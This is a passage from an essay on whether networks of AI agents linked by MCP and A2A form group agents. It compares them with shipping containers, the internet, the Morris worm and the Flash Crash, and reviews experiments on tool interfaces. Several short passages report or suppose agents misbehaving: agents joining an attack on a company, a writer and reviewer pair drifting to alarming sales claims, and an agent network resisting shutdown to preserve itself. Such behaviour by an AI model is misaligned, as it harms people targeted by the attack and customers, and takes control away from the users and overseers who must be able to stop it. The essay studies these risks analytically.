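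These figures illustrate a method but do not measure agency, since a random choice is hard for any model to predict. Still, they suggest looking for group agency in the rules a network uses to reach decisions. MCP and A2A contain no rules for combining agents' preferences, so whoever builds on the protocols has to supply them.

### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats emergent capabilities and emergent goals as separate risks. To illustrate an emergent capability, it describes a workflow that links three narrow systems, for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals. Together they might design dangerous compounds, which is far beyond what any of them could do alone.

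Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. It may be unreasonable to say that a single termite aims to build a mound, but assuming that the colony has this aim helps predict a good deal of what it does. Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together they steadily shift users' political views.

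The causal test is stricter about this example. Suppose that angry posts about one party attract clicks, so the bots promote them and opinion drifts. Now suppose the posts still attract clicks but no longer change anyone's mind. If the bots carry on as before, the political shift was a side effect, however predictable. If they try other posts until opinion moves again, the group has a political goal. List's view lies somewhere between the two tests, since he treats successful prediction as evidence of agency but not as agency itself.

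Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that all this is speculative. In February 2025, they knew of robots modelled on termites that build structures without central control, but of no collective agency among advanced AI agents. They were writing before the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company.

Experiments have since found that groups of language models can coordinate as more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested groups of ten agents that guessed without seeing each other's guesses and were told only whether the group's result was too high or too low. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, agents instructed to think about what others might do took on complementary roles that served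 the group's goal. But the experimenter had set that goal. The result is good evidence of integration and shows how much an operator's instructions can influence it.

### Four kinds of linked system

In one fixed pipeline, a script translates a hotel's new reviews every night, scores them and enters the scores in a spreadsheet. The script has representations of a sort, but no motivational states. If the hotel began to reward the staff who got the worst scores, the script would run as before. Its parts do not adjust to each other or to the consequences of their output, so the proof by Jørgensen and colleagues gives a reason to rule out agency here, however many steps somebody adds.

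A travel assistant built from one model that calls many tools can meet List's three conditions and pass the causal test. It has the traveller's dates, has the goal of getting her to Lisbon, and searches for a bus if it receives news of a rail strike. But the agency belongs to the model, because swapping one booking tool for another leaves the goal unchanged, while a new instruction to the model changes it immediately. Adding tools gives the model more ways to get her to Lisbon but doesn't change the goal. A tool that contains another model may also adapt, in which case the system is a team of models.

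**A team under an orchestrator.** A team can also pass both tests, usually with the goal its orchestrator was given. But in a setup like the actor-critic method, the team's goal could differ from that one. Suppose a shop's orchestrator asks one agent to write product descriptions and another to review them, and the reviewer learns from sales data which descriptions to rate highly. The writer aims for good ratings, and the reviewer aims to forecast sales accurately. If customers start to respond to alarming claims, the reviewer will learn to rate those claims highly and the writer will make more of them. The pair then pursues sales, even if the shop asked only for clear descriptions and nobody told either agent to sell.

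The accounts are most likely to disagree about an open market with no centre. Its members adapt constantly, so the proof about parts that do not adapt does not apply to them. Jørgensen and colleagues include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might intuitively see as a collective agent. But List's conditions require representations and motivations that belong to the group, and a market need not have any. Prices carry information, but they are not goals of the market.

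Agents with consistent preferences can form a group whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose one agent prefers x to y to z, another y to z to x, and a third z to x to y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. These group preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking of the outcomes can describe them. Markets do not decide by such votes, but the example shows why one cannot assume that linked agents share a common goal. Markets can also do great damage without one. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to each other contributed to a 15-minute fall in American share prices that cost about $1 trillion, according to an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

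*From AGI to ASI* (2026) is more confident that markets will produce group agents, arguing that specialisation forces AI agents to coordinate and that group agency "may easily emerge" from this. By List's standard, coordination is not enough, because strikers coordinate without forming a group agent. The paper's other example, a fully automated corporation, is more convincing. A corporation has accounts, targets and a procedure for making decisions, so AI agents that set one up would have built what coordination alone lacks. A market seems more likely to contain group agents of this kind than to become one.

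### Whose goal it is

A sceptic can reply that any goal in such a system belongs to the user or the orchestrator, and that the other components have none. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a similar, older view in philosophy that groups have only "aggregated" agency, the sum of what their members do, and no agency of their own.

List answers a similar objection about responsibility. People design, own and switch on AI systems, but he compares this to how parents shape their children, which does not make an adult's actions the parents' own. The comparison applies only to systems that already qualify as agents, so it cannot show that a particular network is one.

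For most current systems the sceptic's reply looks right, and an experimenter can check it by changing one thing at a time. If a new request from the user redirects the whole network, the goal was the user's. If replacing the orchestrator with a different model removes an aim, the aim was probably the orchestrator's. An aim that survives both changes might still belong to the members, since copies of one base model could all have picked up the same tendency in training. The experimenter would therefore also have to replace the members with unrelated models.

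The reply fails if the aim survives all of this and appears in nobody's instructions. The shop's two agents could be such a case. New models in both roles would probably drift towards sales again as long as the reviewer kept learning from sales data, because the aim comes from how the roles fit together. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents could also come to rely on each other so heavily that the group acts to preserve itself. Each agent might keep the agents it depends on running only to finish its own task, and the network as a whole could then resist being shut down. A sceptic could still call this resistance a means to the users' ends, but the users never asked for it and might object if they knew.

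A shop that owns both of its agents could run these experiments in an afternoon, but in an open market nobody has the authority to replace everyone else's agents.

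## What earlier interoperability standards made possible and what they broke

Ports, computer networks and stock markets have long connected equipment that different people own, and, as with AI tools, nobody could replace everyone else's parts. Their history shows what happened when separately built things began to fit together. In each case, it helps to ask what the parts could do before, what the common interface added, who decided what the connected parts were for, and which failure was new.

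### The shipping container

In 1950, ships, trains and trucks could already carry goods around the world. The bottleneck was the dock, where gangs of workers moved barrels, sacks and crates piece by piece, and a ship often spent two-thirds of its productive time in port. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a 1964 breakdown of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 49% of the total and the ocean voyage 24%.

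In 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, sent 58 containers from Port Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. Making the metal boxes was easier than matching cranes, ships, trucks and railway wagons to them, and for years each shipping company chose the size that suited its own cargo. A crane that began work in 1959 could handle 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times as much as a gang of dockers, but before buying one, a port had to know what size of container would arrive.

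The US Federal Maritime Board set standard dimensions in 1961 and restricted its construction subsidies to container ships that used them. The International Standards Organization adopted a set of lengths in 1964, after a compromise between American and European interests, and standardised strength and lifting requirements in 1965. Leasing companies then had a reason to expand, because they could rent the same box to anyone. Container services across the Atlantic began in 1966. The consulting firm McKinsey measured the change on routes from Britain and Europe, and Bernhofen and colleagues reproduce its figures:

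| | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled by dock labour, tons per hour | 1.7 | 30 |
| European ports loading for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Insurance on Australia–Europe imports, per ton | £0.24 | £0.04 |

The journey between Europe and Australia also fell from 70 days to 34.

A container port is of little use for foreign trade until another country has one too. In their analysis, Bernhofen and colleagues therefore count a pair of countries as connected only when both have container facilities. The first country to adopt gains no partners, the tenth gains nine and the 122nd gains 121. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each new user of a standard makes it more valuable to the others. By 1983, 122 of the 157 countries in the sample had adopted containers, which gave 7,381 connected pairs out of a possible 12,246.

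The amount of trade that containers created is hard to estimate. Bernhofen and colleagues first compared pairs of countries that had both adopted containers with pairs that had not, using trade data from 1962 to 1990. They estimated that after 15 years containers had raised trade by about 1,240% among rich countries, making it more than 13 times as large, and by about 900% among all countries. These estimates look too high, because world trade grew only about sevenfold over the period, although small trade flows can grow faster than the total. Countries did not adopt containers at random. In the full sample, trade between adopters was already growing at a different rate before containers arrived, so Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution in attributing the growth to containers.

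Their second comparison covered only pairs of countries that had both adopted containers, and compared products that fit in containers with products that don't, such as assembled cars and heavy machinery. Trade in the products that fit grew 17.4% more among rich countries and 14.1% more worldwide, where the difference took 10 to 15 years to appear. These estimates are more likely to be causal, but they leave out any effect of better ports and railways on the other goods. The full effect probably lies between the two sets of figures, which are very far apart.

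Manufacturers, shops and armies decided what containers were used for. By 1970, half of American military cargo on the critical routes to Vietnam travelled in containers. McLean's ships initially came back with the containers empty, and the historian Marc Levinson argues that this spare capacity helped containers spread in East Asia. Nobody foresaw the scale of the result. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories by making it cheaper to ship goods to the American South, but he did not consider that factories much further away could use them too. The worldwide supply chains that followed were emergent in the weak sense, but they show no sign of having any goal beyond those of the firms in them.

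When 11 loading ports became three, a strike or a storm at one of them could hold up far more of the trade. Cheap handling also made very large ships worthwhile, and in March 2021 one of these, the *Ever Given*, ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days. Sealing the containers protected the cargo from theft, but it also made smuggling easier because the people handling them couldn't see what was inside.

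### The thin waist of the internet

Before the internet, universities and armed forces had computer networks that ran over telephone lines, radio and satellites. Each network carried messages between its own machines. The Internet Protocol (IP) connected these networks while requiring very little of each one. It divides data into addressed packets, and each network forwards the packets without guaranteeing delivery. Some get lost or arrive out of order, so the computers at the two ends have to detect the gaps and resend the missing packets.

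Engineers picture this design as an hourglass. Many applications sit above the narrow waist, many kinds of network sit below it, and the only way from one to the other is through the common layer. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, tried to make the idea precise. In his definition, one specification is weaker than another if everything it promises follows from what the other promises. For a specification S, let post(S) be the set of applications that programmers could build on it, and pre(S) the set of systems on which they could implement it. If S₁ is weaker than S₂, then

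post(S₁) ⊆ post(S₂) and pre(S₁) ⊇ pre(S₂).

Suppose standard S₂ guarantees that every packet will arrive, while S₁ guarantees only an attempt to deliver it. Any network that meets S₂ also meets S₁, as do many less reliable networks, so the weaker standard has at least as many implementations. But any application that can cope with lost packets will also run on a network that never loses them, so the weaker standard supports no more applications than the stronger one and may support fewer. This second half of the theorem surprises people who assume that a weaker standard is better for everybody.

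Leaving a function out of the common layer sometimes loses nothing, because software above the layer can restore it, as the computers at each end do when they resend lost packets. *Interoperable Convergence of Storage, Networking, and Computation* (2017) argues that removing fault detection from the common layer admits more kinds of network without excluding any application. Beck advises deciding which applications are necessary and then choosing the weakest specification that still supports them. He considers the list of necessary applications the most consequential choice, and people whose applications are left off it have good reason to object.

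The theorem does not predict that anyone will adopt a thin standard. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022), which develops the same theory, limits it to how the strength of the waist affects what can sit above and below it, and accepts that other considerations may decide a real design. What can sit above and below also depends on which programs count as acceptable ways to build one layer on another. Beck notes that this class of programs changes as technology improves, which matters for AI agents.

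The internet's common protocol let inventors reach users without building a network. When Tim Berners-Lee created the web around 1990, he needed no new cables and no permission from the networks that would carry it. As with the shipping container, people chose what to use the protocol for, and its designers had not anticipated most of those uses. MCP has a similar structure, with a narrow set of messages connecting AI applications to tools.

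### The Morris worm

A protocol layer with few guarantees, such as IP, also does few checks, so it delivers packets without verifying who sent them or whether the recipients want them. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. By the usual estimate, which was little better than a guess, it infected 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected.

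The Morris worm entered machines in several ways. It used a debugging feature that programmers had left in sendmail, a widely used mail program, which let a stranger send commands in place of an address. It also exploited finger, a service that reported who was logged in to a machine. Finger set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request without checking the request's length, so the worm sent one that was too long, and the excess overwrote part of the running program with the worm's instructions. Finally, the worm guessed passwords and used lists of machines that trusted each other's users.

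According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, not to bring the machines down. Before installing itself on a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven when it got that response. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach machines it had already infected. A machine reached 70 more times would collect about ten extra copies, and many machines slowed to a halt under the load.

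The Morris worm ran only on Sun and VAX computers that used Berkeley versions of Unix. It did not infect other computers on the same network, even though they used the same protocols. The protocols let the worm spread between sites, but the weaknesses it exploited were in software that thousands of sites used. A shared protocol allows people to use different software and hardware, but it doesn't ensure that they will, and a good free program tends to crowd out the alternatives. Agents that communicate over MCP or A2A could be just as uniform if most of them run on a handful of base models.

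### The Flash Crash

In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes how share trading moved from people shouting on exchange floors to computers, and how trading times fell from seconds to microseconds. Floor traders could already match buyers with sellers, but electronic access let a program send orders to any of several markets and react to prices in all of them. In January 2005, the New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the volume in the shares listed there, and a small order took 10.1 seconds on average. By October 2009, the SEC reports, the exchange's share had fallen to 25.1% and the average time to 0.7 seconds. The shift was partly driven by a 2005 rule change that stopped protecting slow, manual price quotations.

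Trading had spread across many venues, but arbitrageurs kept prices aligned by buying an asset where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. On 6 May 2010 the same arbitrage carried a disturbance from one market to the next. The official account is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length.

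At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. (An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.) The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* lists the company's other options as a single block sale, a broker, or an employee managing the sale personally. An employee would probably have stopped to ask why the price was collapsing.

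High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Arbitrageurs also bought many and sold shares at the same time, which passed the pressure on to the stock market. Then the high-frequency traders began trading mostly with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. Under the fund's 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts required about 2,400 more sales, even though hardly any of the trading came from people who wanted to own the contracts.

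By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini market had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started. The prices of some individual shares moved much further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

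Using account-level records of every E-mini transaction, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. This suggests that their programs did not malfunction or switch strategy when the market weakened. The slower market makers did change their pattern. Neither group had ever been willing to hold many contracts, and their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. The fund wanted a hedge and the traders wanted small profits. Each program did roughly what its owner had built it to do, so it would be odd to attribute the crash to any goal of the market as a whole.

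Some dispute about the trigger remains. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers, which would make its program a less likely cause. A later study of the same orders found that half were market orders, which do execute immediately. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the official report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit" and stressed how quickly the disruption had spread between venues.

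The sociologist Charles Perrow had described accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. A system's interactions are complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly see. A system is tightly coupled if each step quickly follows the last, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that people have no time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since trouble in one department may take months to reach another. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will have an occasional disaster however careful its operators are.

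A common interface makes interactions more complex almost automatically, because more parts can reach each other, but it doesn't necessarily tighten the coupling between them. Email connects as many people as any trading system, but most messages can wait an hour without harm. The five-second pause in Chicago worked because it restored some slack, and regulators later added similar pauses for individual shares. In agent systems, a person who approves each tool call also provides slack, as does the A2A state in which a task stops to wait for more information. But slack slows the system, and operators who are paying for speed will be tempted to remove it.

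### Standards without capable agents

Some standards have little effect. In the 1990s, researchers designed languages to do much of what A2A does today. The first was KQML, and the best known came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) traces what became of them.

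Each FIPA message had a label for the kind of act it performed, such as informing, requesting or proposing, and the standard defined each act in a formal logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent that sent "inform" with the content "the flight costs $200" had to believe this, and the intended effect was that the receiver would believe it too. FIPA also specified standard negotiation procedures and a directory where agents could look each other up. As a specification, it was much richer than A2A, which has no formal theory of what a message means.

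The agents rarely ran outside laboratories or closed company systems. FIPA's conversations were long and stateful, while the web was growing through simple requests that a server could answer without keeping a record of earlier ones. MCP moved closer to the web's approach in July 2026, when it dropped its sessions. Even agents that followed the standard could not always work together. Two programs could agree on what "inform" meant, for example, but differ on what counted as a flight. In Agentcities, an experiment that connected agent platforms, developers had to make extra agreements outside the standard before their agents could interoperate.

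The Semantic Web, which Berners-Lee and two colleagues proposed in 2001, was meant to address that second problem. Website owners would label their information with shared formal vocabularies called ontologies, and fairly simple agents would reason over the labels. In the standard example, a family's agents arrange a medical appointment by comparing the clinic's published details with everyone's calendars. This required a lot of labelling, and the people who did it seldom benefited. The web's information also had many gaps and contradictions, which the reasoning programs handled badly. In 2006, Berners-Lee and his colleagues admitted that the idea "remains largely unrealised". Parts of it survived where somebody had a reason to maintain them. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages carried labels from Schema.org, a vocabulary that search engines read.

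The parts could do little before they shared an interface, and the interface added little. The systems' purposes came from researchers and the users they imagined. It is hard to name any new failure beyond wasted effort, because too few people depended on these systems for a breakdown to matter.

Petrova and colleagues conclude that weak agents held these systems back more than the connections between them did. No agent of the time could reason well enough about unfamiliar problems to repay the effort of a complicated standard. Language models changed this by interpreting terms themselves. If one company's system lists a "departure" and another's lists a "leaving time", a 1990s developer had to write a rule that equated them. A language model can usually infer that they match from the tool's description when it uses the tool.

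Beck's theorem helps explain why this favours thin protocols. FIPA's specification was strong, so few systems could implement it. It should have supported many applications, but only if somebody could write them, and in 1998 nobody could write a program that planned a trip from a stranger's description of a service. Language models make it possible to build more kinds of programs on a common layer. A weak specification such as MCP, which leaves most of the meaning to ordinary language, can therefore support applications that no 1990s standard could, however detailed.

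Besides the models, Petrova and colleagues credit the new protocols' use of ordinary web technology. They also argue that open agent systems need a way for people to get paid, which card networks began to supply in 2025. Still, two comparisons suggest that the models mattered most. First, by the 2010s, thousands of companies offered simple, well-documented web interfaces, often for a fee, and a programmer could easily connect any two of them. No network of self-directed agents appeared, because every combination still needed a programmer. Second, language models could call tools before any shared protocol existed. OpenAI released function calling for its own products in June 2023, about 17 months before MCP.

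The change has brought a different kind of failure. When two 1990s agents had mismatched vocabularies, they typically could not complete the exchange, and someone noticed. A language model will usually go ahead on its best guess. If a tool's description says "removes inactive customers", the model may assume that the tool takes them off the mailing list when it actually deletes their accounts. Petrova and colleagues point out that nothing proves a model's interpretation matches what the tool's author meant, and they regard this as the direct tradeoff for the flexibility.

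### How far the comparison goes

Most of these cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often a common interface transforms anything. Many other standards are largely forgotten. OSI, a rival to the internet protocols, lost despite the backing of governments and the International Organization for Standardization. UDDI, a public directory for web services that opened around 2000, shut down within the decade. The same bias affects the disasters, because people write far more about the worm and the Flash Crash than about days when the markets worked.

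People supplied the goals in every case, directly or through programs they had written for a purpose, so these cases provide only limited evidence about emergent agency. Shipping containers don't adapt, so the absence of group goals in a container port is unsurprising and offers little reassurance about AI tools. Trading programs are more like AI tools because they respond to each other within milliseconds, but the fund's program followed one fixed rule and could not change it.

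Earlier components also did not choose their own connections. Shippers decided where a container went, and engineers decided which machines to link. The Morris worm is a partial exception because it searched for new machines by itself, but it could use only the handful of methods Morris had given it and could not invent another. An agent with access to a directory of tools can try a combination that no person has considered. In the older cases, the slow step was people's search for useful combinations, and ten years passed between McLean's first voyage and regular container services across the Atlantic. If agents search faster, both useful and harmful combinations may turn up sooner than this history suggests. Agents might also avoid some harm, since one that can read a price could notice that the price had halved and stop selling.

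## Experiments that change only the interface

Shipping containers, the internet and electronic trading all spread while many other things were changing, so historians can only estimate how much the common interface contributed. With AI tools, researchers can test this more directly by changing only the interface, and several teams have tried something like this since 2025. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because an interface can help an agent in three ways and the experiments do not all measure the same one.

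Suppose an agent has to report how much stock a warehouse holds. If an MCP server is the only route to the stock database, the server provides access, and the agent can look up a figure it would otherwise have to guess. If the agent could already query the database with its own code but often made mistakes, the server provides ease of use, and might raise the success rate from 60% to 90%. If the agent would have found the right answer anyway, the server can only change the amount of time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the agent uses.

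### An older general interface

Most of the experiments compare MCP with a command line, or shell, where a user types instructions and the computer replies in text. Unix programmers settled its main conventions in the 1970s. Programs read and write text, so a user can feed the output of one into another, even if their authors worked independently. An agent with a shell and the right password can also use a standard program such as curl to send requests to most online services that offer an interface to programmers. A code interpreter, which runs whatever program the model writes, is just as general.

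An agent that loses MCP but keeps its shell is still connected to other tools. The shell is an older general interface, which the agent learned to use well from the manuals and forum posts in its training data. If the agent performs equally well with and without MCP, then MCP added no ability in that setting, but the connection to tools may still have been essential.

### Access

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, August 2025) is the broadest comparison of models with and without tools. It covered six commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude-4, and 30 suites of MCP tools. The test, MCPGauge, took about 20,000 model calls and cost over $6,000. On 25 existing problem sets, the tools lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 9.5%. The loss was 1.4% on everyday comprehension, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code.

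Many of these problems did not need tools, because the question already contained what a good reader needs. They included law school admission test questions and how-to articles that the model had to continue sensibly. Song and colleagues told the models to use the tools anyway and analysed only the runs in which they did. This is decent evidence that unnecessary search results can distract a model, at least in the six tested, which newer models have since replaced. There were exceptions where a tool could plausibly help. GPT-4's score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 39% to 65% with access to tools that included the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

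MCPGauge also had 160 prompts that required outside information, such as today's weather. For these, the experimenters recorded whether the model called a suitable tool, not whether its answer was right. GPT-4 called a suitable tool 10% of the time on the first turn and 34% after a follow-up message, while Claude-4 went from 38% to 86%. The experiment therefore measured accuracy mainly on prompts where access to tools hardly mattered.

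Access matters much more in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). Agents attempted 729 office tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT requests, GitLab for software projects, and ERPNext for orders and accounts. Some agents had MCP tools from popular open-source servers, some had a terminal (a command line plus files), and some used a web browser as a person would. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed and the average cost per task.

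| Model | MCP tools | Terminal | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 72.2%, $3.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 79.9%, $3.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 73.4%, $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 68.9%, $0.69 |

The MCP agents did worse mainly because their servers lacked tools the tasks required. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. ServiceNow's server offered 83 narrow tools, and no model completed more than 18.5% of the tasks with them. ERPNext's offered only seven, but these could create, read, update or delete any kind of record, and every model completed more than 55%. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent a single MCP-style tool that could send any request to the platform, it closed nearly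 the whole gap. They therefore attribute the gap to the tool catalogues rather than the protocol.

The terminal agent had gaps too. It failed every task in which an administrator had to act as another user, because that feature depends on cookies in a browser session. A browser agent can do this with two clicks. With Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow's 330 tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. Choosing the right agent for every task would raise the success rate to 89.1%, compared with 73.6% for the terminal agent alone and 72.4% for the browser agent alone. Part of that increase comes from having two attempts, since even two runs of the same agent would fail on somewhat different tasks.

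Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with both interfaces, no better than with either one, although an agent with both should be able to capture some of the gain. The stronger Opus 4.6 scored 83.0% with both, compared with 79.1% with only the terminal and 77.6% with only the browser, though luck may explain some of this small margin. To benefit from both sets of abilities, the model had to know which one to use, much as Ngo argued about the system that combines modules.

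Access also depends on what an owner will permit. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) argue that an unrestricted shell lets an agent do anything its account can do, whereas an MCP server can keep the password from the agent, offer one read-only query and log every call. They are Microsoft engineers and report no experiment to support this argument. A hospital that would never allow an agent a shell on its records system might allow that one query. MCP would then give the agent access it would otherwise lack, even though a shell could have reached the same records. None of the experiments here would detect that effect.

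### Ease of use

The terminal agents in Bechard's experiment could do things that the MCP agents could not, so the comparison mixes the effect of greater access with the effect of an easier interface. In *MCP vs. CLI*, a Scale Labs study, Hou, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) separated the two by generating a command from the definition of every MCP tool, so that both interfaces offered exactly the same operations on the same servers. The 50 tasks took place in two simulated companies, one with about 2,000 records and 113 tools, the other with over 30,000 records and 140 tools. A task usually required 50 to 100 tool calls. The team ran each task at least four times per interface, and a language model graded the results against a checklist written by people.

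The interface affected earlier models' results, though not always in the same direction. In the company with more data, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 17.7% of tasks with commands and 8.5% with MCP. In the smaller company, it did better with MCP, completing 11.8% of tasks compared with 7.3% with commands. GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning turned off failed almost every task, but it met about 9% more of the checklist with commands, largely because it made fewer mistakes in choosing tools and writing queries. With reasoning turned on, it made far fewer of these mistakes with either interface, and the gap almost disappeared.

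The strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did about equally well with either interface. Hou and colleagues think that once a model makes few mistakes with its tools, the remaining failures come from poor planning and incomplete searches, which an interface can't fix. That seems plausible, but the models' similar results are weak evidence that the interface makes no difference to them. The paper's figures for cost per run and per solved task imply that these two models completed only 14% to 17% of tasks. With about 200 runs per interface, a real difference of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

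Another way to present the same tools is to let the model call them from code it writes. A model that calls tools one at a time may have to take all 500 invoices into its context to find the largest. With code, the model writes a short program that fetches the invoices, compares them and returns only the largest.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared tool calls written as code with ordinary structured calls on 309 test items and 14 models. Code did at least as well in 11 models, but its average was slightly lower, at 77.0% against 78.6%. The average was lower because three OpenAI models wrote the two-character escape sequence for a line break where the program needed a real one, which made longer programs crash. Without those three models, code averages 82.3% and structured calls 78.0%. The functions in this test only returned their inputs, so it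 measured whether models could write the right request, not whether they could finish a job.

In one case, the interface also set a hard limit on what a model could do, beyond making the task more or less convenient. Claude Sonnet 5 could issue 70 structured calls at once without an error, but got only 75% of items right when it needed 72, and none when it needed 100. With code, which can express any number of calls as a loop, it handled all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol handled 100 calls in either format.

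*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, November 2026) tested whole jobs, using 119 task instances on 12 mock MCP servers with 42 tools. Rai registered the analysis in advance. Three models with publicly downloadable parameters called the tools either one at a time or from code. The last column shows the results when Rai left out short notes on the form of each tool's output, such as whether it returned a list.

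| Model | Plain MCP | Code with notes | Code without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

For Gemma and Nemotron, a few words of documentation mattered more than the choice between code and plain MCP. Bechard and colleagues found something similar when they let terminal agents keep notes for later tasks. The notes mostly recorded field names, valid values and pitfalls, and they raised success rates by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points, depending on the platform. A comparison of two interfaces can therefore end up measuring differences in their documentation. Rai wrote the documentation personally and built the tasks from only 21 templates, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real servers.

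### Cost

Song and colleagues report that the models in MCPGauge read between 3.25 and 236.5 times as much input with tools as without. (The lower figure appears to be the increase, since their rounded totals give a ratio of 4.25.) Some of the extra input is what the tools return. Much of the rest can come from tool descriptions, because a language model retains nothing between requests and many hosts send the full list every time. The official MCP server for GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, has 44 tools. With that server, a job that takes 20 requests could involve sending 880 descriptions, most of them for tools the agent never uses.

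Published estimates put the cost of MCP at about 3 to 35 times that of a command line. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, tried to settle the question with one fixed GitHub task. The agent had to find a reported problem, make a separate copy of the code, apply a fix, save it, ask for the fix to be merged, and count the files in a folder. They tested seven scaffolds and five models, and checked the result themselves instead of trusting the agent's report.

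Thirteen pairings of a scaffold with a model completed the task through both MCP and the command line. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Repeating an identical run typically changed its token count by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the thirteen ratios fall within that noise. Alier Forment and colleagues call their comparison inconclusive and suggest that the earlier estimates disagree because each was based on a few points from the same wide spread.

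The scaffold made a bigger difference. Two minimal scaffolds, pi and Tau, don't support MCP, yet they completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment, using a median of about 15,000 tokens. The other five used 5 to 28 times as many even with no MCP server attached. One fairly small model used 17,416 tokens under Tau and 2.4 million under OpenAI's Codex scaffold with MCP. MCP added no access here, because GitHub's command-line program could already do everything the job required.

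Such comparisons also need care because agents may not use the interface they are given. In an earlier trial by the same team, 21 runs had a working MCP server attached, but only six agents used MCP alone. Six used only the shell, six used both and three called no tools. Telling agents which interface to use made little difference, but removing the password for the other one did. An experimenter who checks only which tools an agent had, and not which it used, may therefore report the cost of the wrong interface.

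Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, got a clearer result from 193 tasks, 93 computations and 100 repairs to real software. They ran each task three times with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The agents had either their usual tools, mainly a shell, or a single MCP tool that ran code. Since a code interpreter can itself be an MCP tool, the supposed rivalry between code execution and MCP looks a bit artificial. Pass rates with the code tool were within three percentage points of those with the cheapest alternative in every case. The code tool cut costs by about 25% for Claude Code on computations and 20% for Codex on repairs. In the other two cases it was 7% cheaper and 14% more expensive, but those differences could be due to chance.

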